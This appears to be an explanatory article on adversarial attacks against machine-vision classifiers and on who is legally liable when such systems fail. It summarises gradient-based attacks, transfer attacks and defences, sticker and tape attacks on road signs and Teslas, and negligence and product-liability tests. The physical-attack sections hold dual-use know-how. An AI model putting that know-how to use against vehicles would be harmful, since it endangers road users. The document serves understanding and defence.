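# Fooling Machine Perception, and Whether Designers Are Liable When Their Systems Fail Outside Tested Conditions

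## How learned perception is tested and how the law assigns blame

Machine perception is the branch of artificial intelligence that turns camera images and other sensor readings into judgements about the surroundings. It might identify a red shape ahead as a stop sign, or a figure at the kerb as a person about to cross. Driverless cars, drones and face-recognition gates all depend on it. Programmers once wrote much of the processing by hand, but a computer now mostly learns it from examples, and even its makers struggle to predict how the finished program will respond to a picture unlike those examples. When such a picture leads to an injury, engineers want to know why the program failed and whether a test would have caught the problem, and courts must decide who pays.

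### What a test score measures

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), an essay by lawyers and computer scientists, describes the usual way to build one. Developers gather a large set of pictures, called the training set, each with its correct label; tumour scans, for instance, might be labelled "malignant" or "benign". The model is a stack of layers containing adjustable numbers. It produces a label for each picture, a formula measures how far that label is from the correct one, and a procedure adjusts the numbers in every layer to bring the next output closer. After many rounds over the training set, the developers use the model on new pictures.

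A high score on the training set proves little, since a model could simply memorise every label. Developers therefore hold back some labelled pictures, the test set, and count how many of those the model gets right. The reasoning resembles that of an opinion poll, and Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write it out. Call the model f, and let D be the distribution from which pictures x and their true labels y come. What everybody cares about is the error rate over the whole of D:

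L_D(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, for (x, y) drawn from D

Nobody can collect all of D, so developers estimate the error by measuring it on a finite sample S. With 10,000 test pictures, the measured accuracy is within about one percentage point of the accuracy on D, at 95% confidence. But statistics doesn't justify extending this estimate to pictures from outside D. The score holds for the model's training distribution, which is the range of situations that its training data, and usually its test data, come from.

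Calo and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on pictures of blue flowers, which may learn that blue things are flowers. A model that has learned this rule will score well on a test set that also contains only blue flowers, but it will fail to recognize red roses. More testing on the held-out pictures won't expose the problem, because they also lack flowers of other colors.

A model's score can fall even when new test pictures come from nearly the same source. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object categories. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the same labelling instructions. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to small differences in difficulty, because the old scores came back almost exactly when they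 kept only the easiest candidate pictures. Years of tuning models to the old test pictures do not seem to explain it, since the newest models should then have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. People do not seem to share the weakness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites an experiment in which humans did about equally well on both sets.

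Today's models are much better than those of 2018. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the blurred and noisy pictures in older robustness tests are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on data from the open web, where such pictures are common. They therefore invented six artificial distortions meant to be unlike the training data. The best models they tested matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, reversing the result of such comparisons a few years earlier. Still, one large model labelled 99.8% of undistorted pictures correctly and only 24.6% of pictures with assorted image patches pasted over them.

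*OODBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images and text together and answer in text, including, in some systems, decisions about what to do next. On data outside their training distribution, the models were less accurate and sometimes gave false answers with great confidence. A designer therefore cannot rely only on having the machine slow down when it is unsure.

A single accuracy score also does not show whether a model's errors are random or concentrated on particular questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 easy questions, grouped in families of four close variants, with repeated tries at each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Visual perception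 accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. If errors were random, a model with a 97% success rate would get all sixteen answers right for only about 61% of families (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The real figure is far higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. This helps testers, because they can find failures that repeat. The figures do not measure the error rate in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues picked questions that some model had already got wrong.

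### Attacks, and situations nobody sampled

Attackers sometimes create inputs that fall outside the tested range. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Often the attacker takes something the model would otherwise get right and alters it in a way that people would overlook or think harmless. The attacker may compute this change with knowledge of the model's internal workings (a white-box attack) or without it (a black-box attack).

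At other times, unusual inputs arise without anyone intending harm. Gilmer and colleagues list stop signs that blow over in the wind, junctions that ought to have a stop sign but don't, and pedestrians who wear shirts printed with road signs.

A stop sign lying face down in the grass looks the same to a camera whether a storm or a vandal knocked it over. Gilmer and colleagues remark that knocking a sign over is easier and more reliable than computing a subtle pattern of stickers. This raises the question of why accidents and attacks should be treated separately.

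Testing gradually reduces the risk of accidental failure, because as a company drives more miles and collects more unusual cases, the ones it has yet to see are increasingly rare. An attacker searches for those remaining cases, so their rarity offers no protection. Gilmer and colleagues describe the contest as a game in which the order of moves matters. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can gather samples of it and train a new model on them. A manufacturer that ships a finished model has moved first, and the attacker can then study it at leisure. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field from the American standards agency NIST, also separates attacks from other failures, and leaves out those that arise from design flaws without an adversary.

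Attacks and accidental errors are harder to separate technically than legally. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that a model's errors under attack and its errors on randomly corrupted pictures are two manifestations of the same phenomenon, and that work on either should help with the other. If they are right, a maker who measures many errors on noisy pictures also has some reason to suspect that the model is vulnerable to attack, which could matter when a court asks what the maker should have anticipated. The law would still treat the two events differently, because an attack involves a second wrongdoer.

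### What a designer can rule out in advance

No team can test every road in every weather, so makers of driving systems limit the conditions under which they say their systems will work. A system's operational design domain is the conditions under which it is "specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes this wording from the engineering association SAE. The conditions may concern weather, geography, time of day or the road itself. Standardland's *ODD*, another glossary entry, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

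A limit of this kind helps only if the vehicle responds when it reaches it. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle detects when its operating conditions no longer hold and then either hands control back to a human driver or brings itself to a safe state. Who has to act depends on the level of automation. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, jointly published by the standards body ISO and SAE in 2021, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the system handles part of the driving and a person remains the driver. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over when conditions fall outside that domain or something breaks. If that person fails to respond, the car may simply stop in its lane. At Level 4, the system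 must reach a safe state without help.

These roles follow from the system's design, not from what people do. Under the taxonomy, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". This engineering definition doesn't settle whether a company that expects such neglect has designed its product well, or whether a sentence in the manual is enough when the software could have prevented the feature from switching on.

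The design domain also differs from the training distribution. Engineers describe the design domain in words, in terms of roads and weather, but nobody has a full description of the training distribution, which is whatever ended up in the data. A stop sign with tape across it, at a sunny junction inside the mapped area, is clearly within the design domain but quite possibly unlike anything the model learned from.

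The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that draft United Nations rules would make manufacturers describe in writing a system's geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and the other road users it may meet. A UN forum approved the rules in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and its maker must keep monitoring it after sale. The written descriptions are likely to appear in lawsuits because they record what the maker said the car could handle.

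### What a court asks

Someone injured by a machine can usually sue in tort, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful harm. American law offers two main kinds of claim.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the link between the two was close enough for liability to be fair (proximate cause). Under strict product liability, a commercial seller is liable for harm from a defective product, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, sets out three kinds of defect: manufacturing, design and warning defects. These categories come from the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American law that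 the American Law Institute adopted in 1998.

New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions describe a worker who removes a food slicer's guard to wipe the blade clean. The blade keeps spinning because the maker fitted no interlock to stop it. This is a design defect because every slicer of that model lacks the interlock. If one slicer had left the factory with a cracked guard, that would be a manufacturing defect, and a missing label about the blade would be a failure to warn. Flaws in learned perception are nearly always design defects, because every car that runs the same version of the software has the same learned parameters and will tend to make the same mistake.

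Under the consumer-expectations test, a jury can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* quotes the version long used in Nevada, which asks whether a product is "more dangerous than would be contemplated by the ordinary user". New Jersey applies this test to the slicer, and a kitchen worker may well expect a blade to stop when its guard comes off. The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. In the Third Restatement's form, the injured person must usually point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risk. For the slicer, that alternative is the interlock, and the parties would argue over its price, how many finger injuries it would prevent and whether it makes the machine worse at slicing. A negligence claim over the same slicer would focus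 on what the maker knew of earlier injuries and what it did about them.

States disagree about which test to use. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, counts about half as having dropped or restricted the consumer test, which critics find vague and easy for juries to misuse. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, defend the alternative-design requirement, which they helped write, as the majority position in the case law. Opponents object that the requirement turns one useful kind of evidence into something every injured person must produce.

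Neither test fits a trained model well. It is hard to say what an ordinary buyer expects of a camera that faces a sign with tape on it. Whether there was a reasonable alternative design is also open to dispute. When Li and colleagues trained their failing model further on pictures with the same six distortions, its score on the pasted patches rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, while its score on clean pictures barely moved (99.8% to 99.2%). A claimant could cite this result as evidence of a better design. The defence would reply that developers must know the distortion before they can train on it, and that Li and colleagues do not recommend this method as a way to general robustness. Some legal systems address the hindsight problem with a development-risk defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time.

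### Foreseeability and other people's acts

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the designer's place would have anticipated that kind of harm. The answer depends almost entirely on how specifically the kind of harm is described. It is easy to foresee that people will deface road signs, but not that four particular strips of tape will make a particular network read a speed limit. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to insist on the particular chain of events.

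Abungu, who writes about AI agents that act with little or no human oversight, sides with the injured, arguing that developers who chose to build systems whose behaviour they cannot predict should not benefit from that unpredictability. Abungu therefore wants courts to accept broad categories of harm when they decide whether a duty exists, and to examine the facts more closely when they later consider breach and proximate cause. The argument is strongest where developers had a choice, such as which pictures to collect or where to let a car drive, and weaker where no one yet knows how to build a model without the flaw. Abungu grants that different judges might reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

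Causation depends partly on whether the crash would have happened anyway. A driver who was going too fast to stop might have hit the pedestrian even if the system had read the sign correctly. Causation can also depend on an intervening act, which is conduct by somebody else that comes between the designer's choice and the harm. American courts tend to hold the designer liable if the act was foreseeable, but not if it was extraordinary. It is foreseeable that a colleague might absent-mindedly switch the slicer on during cleaning, but probably not that a colleague would do it to maim someone. Even so, a deliberate crime does not always relieve the designer of liability.

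A tampered sign does not fit neatly into any of these. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) asks whether a drone maker is negligent if it uses the best image recognition available and an attacker still fools it. The paper found no settled answer. Courts had generally not held software vendors liable for ordinary hacking under product liability, and the industry had no agreed practice for guarding against adversarial examples that a judge could use to assess the maker's efforts. Calo and colleagues argue more firmly that failing to anticipate such tricks is as irresponsible as poor computer security in general. The new UN rules give courts a benchmark for driving systems, but comparing a system with a competent human driver is of little help when the system is fooled by a sticker that no human would notice.

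### Who may have to pay

The designer is seldom the only party who might be liable. The attacker is the obvious alternative and may also face prosecution. Siva Kumar and colleagues think American prosecutors could use the federal anti-hacking statute against someone who puts stickers on a stop sign, on the somewhat strained theory that the stickers transmit damaging code to the car. But the attacker may never be found, or may have no money. The user may owe damages for careless driving or for ignoring instructions. Another candidate is the fleet operator, which the ISO and SAE taxonomy calls the "dispatching entity" and which checks each driverless vehicle and puts it into service. Suppliers may be liable too, though it can be hard to tell which part failed. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a drone whose maker took a model from academic researchers, converted it to different software and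 ran it on a commercial cloud service. Insurers often pay the victim first and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

In every such failure, how damages are divided among the parties depends on two questions. The first is whether someone deliberately pushed the system outside the range its makers had tested, for example with a strip of tape, or whether it met untested conditions in ordinary use, such as an unfamiliar road. The second is whether reasonable testing could have revealed the failure in time for someone with a duty to prevent it to act.

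## Small changes to an image that reverse a classifier's answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network mislabel it. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. The altered pictures, which they called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals by eye. One would expect a good image classifier to keep its answer after such small changes, as a person does.

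Szegedy and colleagues treated a picture x as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a wrong label l and looks for the smallest change r such that the model f gives f(x + r) = l and x + r is still a valid picture. Finding the exact smallest change is too hard when f is a neural network, so they used an optimisation routine that balanced the size of the change against the model's loss for the label l. They got AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, to label a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average change per pixel was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

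Random changes reduced accuracy far less than changes found by search. On handwritten digits, a search found changes of about 0.06 per pixel that reduced a network's accuracy to zero. With random noise about fifteen times stronger, a person could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

### The fast gradient sign attack

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single calculation:

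x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture and x' the altered one. L is the loss, the same measure of error that developers use in training. ∇L is its gradient with respect to the picture, a list with one number per pixel giving how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. Every pixel therefore shifts by the same small amount, ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. Training uses the same kind of gradient to lower the loss, but changes the model instead of the picture.

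Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The pattern of plus and minus signs looks like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. The researchers multiplied this pattern by 0.007, which matches the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can record, and added it to the photograph. The result still looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

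The method needs the gradient, which makes it a white-box attack. It is also fairly crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it was designed for speed, and that an attacker gets better results by taking many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the total change to any pixel below ε. A version of this repeated attack, projected gradient descent, has become the usual choice in practice, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025).

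### Why many tiny changes add up

A much simpler model shows why the attack works. Suppose a program distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs in greyscale pictures of 10,000 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds the results to get a score s. It then uses the standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to convert the score into the probability that the sign is a speed limit, so a score below zero means "stop". Suppose each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, with some of each, and a picture of a stop sign scores −1. The program then puts the probability of a speed limit at about 27% and correctly answers "stop".

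The attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and darkens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. That is about five brightness steps out of 255. Each pixel adds only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, but all 10,000 push the same way:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

The score goes from −1 to +1, the probability of a speed limit rises from 27% to 73%, and the program changes its answer.

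If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, again by 0.02, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The score typically moves by 0.0002 times the square root of 10,000, which is 0.02. This is a hundredth of what the attacker achieved with changes of the same size. The gap widens as pictures get larger, because the attacker's effect grows with the number of pixels, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of that number.

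Random testing can easily miss such failures. A tester who tried a million random patterns of this strength on the picture would probably never see the score rise by even 0.1 and might reasonably conclude that the program was stable, although one line of arithmetic is enough to find a change of the same size that reverses the answer. Stronger random noise is more informative. Noise fifty times stronger would typically move the score by 1 and flip the answer about one time in six, so the tester could estimate roughly how close the picture lies to the boundary between the two labels. Ford and colleagues drew this connection between errors in noise and errors under attack.

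### Competing explanations

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in tiny, rare pockets scattered everywhere among ordinary pictures, a bit like the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed, arguing that although neural networks aren't linear like the sign program, their designers prefer components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. If the networks also behave almost linearly, the arithmetic above should roughly apply to them.

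There is decent evidence that small changes can fool classifiers because the classifiers respond to them almost linearly. A single straight step of the gradient attack made one digit-reading network err on 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image further along the attack direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which suggests that the errors are not confined to small pockets of inputs. They also tested a strongly non-linear model, which responds only to inputs close to patterns it has learned. The attack still fooled it more than half the time, but the model's average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Models of this type, however, generalise poorly.

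Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, but it is less help in explaining why a model gives weight to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function g that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. Some features are useful but not robust, and ordinary training does not steer a model away from them, because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

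To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and slightly changed each training picture so that a standard model would assign it another, randomly chosen category. They then relabelled the picture with that category. A picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new model on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and the 10% expected from guessing. In a harsher version, all pictures from a given category received the same wrong label, so a model relying on visible shapes would have learned to answer wrongly. The new model still scored 43.7%. Only the nearly invisible changes linked the pictures to useful labels, so they must have carried real information about what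 cats and dogs look like.

The experiment is hard to explain if adversarial changes are pure noise, but it doesn't account for every case. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh, who found that a little of the accuracy in the random version could come from traces of robust features. They also cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that use no predictive features, so some adversarial examples may simply be bugs.

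More recent work looks for the cause inside the network or in the geometry of images. Gorton and Lewis (2025) note that researchers still have no agreed explanation, and propose one in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In their account, networks store more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap. The overlap rarely matters on normal pictures, because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly so that the interference adds up. In small artificial networks, they found that more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and that training against attacks reduced the overlap. For a real image classifier, they could show only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure, because nobody yet knows how to adjust the overlap in a full-sized network.

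In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to a category. They repeatedly started from random static and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. Then they estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. That number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network, compared with around 10 to 20 for natural photographs of one CIFAR-10 category. A category that extends through nearly the whole space will lie close to almost any image, so an attacker needs to change an image only slightly to reach it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller categories resisted attacks better. This is a correlation, and Salvatore and colleagues derive the link between size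 and distance only for a simplified geometric model.

These accounts overlap, and they could all be partly right. The one from Ilyas and colleagues has the most direct consequence for testing. If a model relies on faint patterns that predict labels, the held-out test pictures will contain the same patterns, as with the blue flowers, and using them will raise the model's test score.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

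An attacker may not need access to the model inside a product, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Examples built for one network made the other err 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. Enlarging the changes by roughly two thirds raised the error rate to 43%, while random noise of the enlarged size still caused errors on less than 3% of pictures.

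Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between models because models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, close to those of the same linear classifier. In their tests, when a simple linear model and a deep network both misread an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to features the models share. They trained five network designs on their relabelled pictures, and those that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by examples built for the original model.

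In what Yan and Yin call a black-box transfer attack, an attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, attacks it with full knowledge of its workings, and uses the result on the real target. A manufacturer therefore gains only limited protection by keeping its model secret. Combining several models doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve networks, and examples aimed at only one of them still made the combined model err 87.9% of the time. Transfer can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, even though any single attempt is far from certain to work, as the 5.9% shows.

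### Training against the attack

The most obvious defence is to put adversarial examples into the training set with their correct labels. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ: the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ of at most ε per pixel ]

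The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging permitted change to each picture, and the outer part is the developer's problem of adjusting the model so that even this change does little harm. In practice, the computer attacks the current model, trains it on the results, and then attacks the updated model, because the old examples soon become less effective. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so how well the training works depends on how good the attack is.

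Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training on digits. It cut the error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, which is consistent with the arithmetic of the sign program. The adversarially trained network's wrong answers still had an average confidence of 81.4%. Its accuracy on normal digits improved slightly.

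However, a network trained only against a one-step attack can learn to make its gradient misleading near each picture. The single step then goes in a harmless direction, although damaging changes still exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, describes how they noticed it. Networks trained this way resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, which makes little sense if the defence is real, since a white-box attacker knows more about the network. The defence failed against an attack that first takes a small random step, away from the misleading spot, and then follows the gradient.

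Other proposed defences failed in much the same way. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs in 2017, and a year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around defences that depended on obscured gradients. The usual mistake was to test a defence only against existing attacks, when a real attacker can design a new one to defeat it. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and count a picture as safe only if all four fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the resulting score is still an upper limit on the true one, because someone may invent a stronger attack.

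### Guarantees that no attack can break

A certified defence avoids this uncertainty by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Yan and Yin describe the leading method, randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label and p_B the share that receive the runner-up. The answer then cannot change as long as the total change to the picture is shorter than

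R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The formula works because a slight change to the original picture barely alters the overall mix of noisy copies, so a label with a comfortable lead keeps it. The system can only estimate the shares from a sample of copies, so in practice the guarantee holds with high probability.

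The guarantee covers only small changes. With noise of σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius R, which limits the length of a change, is about 0.64. This length is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and moving every one of them by a single brightness step gives a length of about 1.5, which is already over the limit. A sticker that fills 50 by 50 pixels and changes each colour value by half the full range makes a change of length about 43, more than sixty times the limit. Stronger noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. The guarantee also doesn't mean the label is correct, only that it will stay the same.

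### The price in ordinary accuracy

The improvement on digits came with no trade-off, but this did not carry over to harder pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, with normally trained models. The figures below are for the most robust model on three standard image collections. ImageNet attacks could change each colour value by up to 4 of 255 steps, and CIFAR attacks by up to 8.

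| Picture collection | Ordinary accuracy of the most robust model | Its accuracy under attack | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The newest leaderboard entry dates from 2024, so an unlisted model may do better. Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from differences in design and training data rather than from robust training. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than normally trained models of the same design, and 17.9 points less accurate than the best model of any design. At least one robust model matched its normally trained counterpart of the same design.

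Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attack always fools the best ordinary ImageNet model, which is roughly true of undefended networks. That model errs on 9% of normal pictures and all attacked ones, while the robust model errs on about 21% of normal pictures and 38% of attacked ones. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have altered more than about 16% of the pictures. The share on any real road is far lower. This comparison treats all errors as equal, but an attacker will aim for the dangerous ones. If an injured person argued that robust training was a safer alternative design, both sides could use such figures.

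### What a robustness score leaves out

Some evidence suggests that models trained to ignore invisible changes come to rely on the same things people do. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated pictures that a network treats as equivalent to a reference picture. Human volunteers recognised the ones generated from a robust network significantly more often than those from a standard one.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a harder test of whether robust classifiers categorize images as people do. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of four highly robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a share of the pictures. The majority view of other participants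 predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time. Each classifier predicted the choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance, on the pictures generated to make it disagree with another classifier.

The average across the four classifiers had to come out near 50%, because on every such picture exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given person. The result does show that none of the four was consistently the one that matched people's answers. The result for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, is more informative. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to be difficult, so the gap would presumably be smaller on everyday photographs, but robust training has clearly not given these models the same categories as people.

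People can also see some of what classifiers respond to in these images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, discusses an experiment in which volunteers guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance. Predicting the computer's mistake is different from making it, but the result suggests that a careful human reviewer could anticipate some of these failures.

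In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, Meyers (2025) concludes that common robustness measures are poor indicators of how models perform against real adversaries. Bunzel qualifies his own figures in a related way, noting that a model's accuracy on corrupted or unfamiliar pictures may be quite different from its accuracy under AutoAttack. The standard tests let an attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. Someone with tape can change a small part of a road sign as much as they like, so the 62% on ImageNet is not an estimate of how often a model would classify such a sign correctly.

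## Stickers on traffic signs, tested on cars people buy

Someone who edits an image file controls every pixel, but someone who tampers with a road sign has much less control. The car's camera captures the sign from changing distances and angles, in varying light, and against a background the attacker can't alter. A change of one brightness step would be lost in the camera's noise, and no printer reproduces every colour exactly.

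### Making a sticker work from a moving car

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers that could cope with these conditions. They photographed stop signs from various distances and angles and in different light, then made more versions by cropping, brightening and warping the photographs. A computer searched for one pattern, δ, that would work across the whole collection:

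minimise over δ: λ·‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + the average, over photographs x_i, of J(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y*)

J is the model f's loss for the attacker's target label y*, which was "Speed Limit 45" in the main tests. A low average loss means the model tends to give this label from every viewpoint. T_i shrinks, shifts or tilts the pattern so that it lies on the sign in photograph i as a real sticker would. The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. The term weighted by λ keeps the change small, and N(δ) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

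The position of the stickers mattered too. Eykholt and colleagues first let the search change any part of the sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. The model was most sensitive to changes in those places, so the researchers put the mask there. They shaped it like graffiti or abstract art, reasoning that drivers see so much graffiti that they ignore it.

In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. With the abstract black and white stickers, the model read it as a 45 mph limit from all 15. Stickers imitating the graffiti words "LOVE" and "HATE" worked from ten. The model was often unsure, and from four positions with the abstract stickers, it gave the false speed limit less than 50% confidence. Discarding unsure answers would not have made the model recognize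 the stop sign, because it gave "stop" even less confidence in those pictures.

For the road test, the researchers mounted a phone camera on a car and drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 mph. They ran the model on every tenth frame. It identified the unaltered sign correctly each time, but labeled the sign with the abstract stickers "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of frames. In a similar test, a second model, trained mostly on German signs, output the attacker's chosen label in 87.5% of frames.

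Eykholt and colleagues trained both models themselves rather than taking them from a car, and had full access to their inner workings. They also cut the sign out of each frame by hand, so the models never had to find it in a street scene. With looser, partly random cropping, the first model wrongly answered "Speed Limit 45" an average of 70% of the time, although 90% of its answers were still wrong in some way.

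A car's software normally has to locate the sign as well as identify it, which is the job of an object detector. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), a follow-up by much of the same team, extended the attack to detectors. The detector no longer reported a stop sign at all when the sign was covered with a printed poster or had stickers on it.

### Early tests on Teslas

Security researchers also tried similar attacks on production cars. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how Tesla's driver-assistance system mistook stickers on the road for lane markings and steered the car into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because drivers can take over with the wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. The 2017 and 2018 updates it listed fixed a separate flaw that had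 let the researchers steer a car with a gamepad. Tesla's argument depends on an attentive driver, so a maker of driverless cars could not rely on it.

In 2020 the security company McAfee published tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose cameras came from the supplier Mobileye. Four computed stickers made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers then removed stickers one at a time and eventually found that a single two-inch strip of black tape, which lengthened the middle stroke of the 3, was enough. On a car with the right features, the driver could double-tap a lever to set cruise control to the speed the camera had read. In the test, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

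McAfee had also built its own webcam-based sign classifier, which identified the sign correctly when stickers were placed at random. The production camera was easier to fool than this laboratory model. The tape also looks like a mark that dirt or a clumsy repair could leave, so a tester who had never heard of adversarial examples might have found the fault by trying worn and damaged digits.

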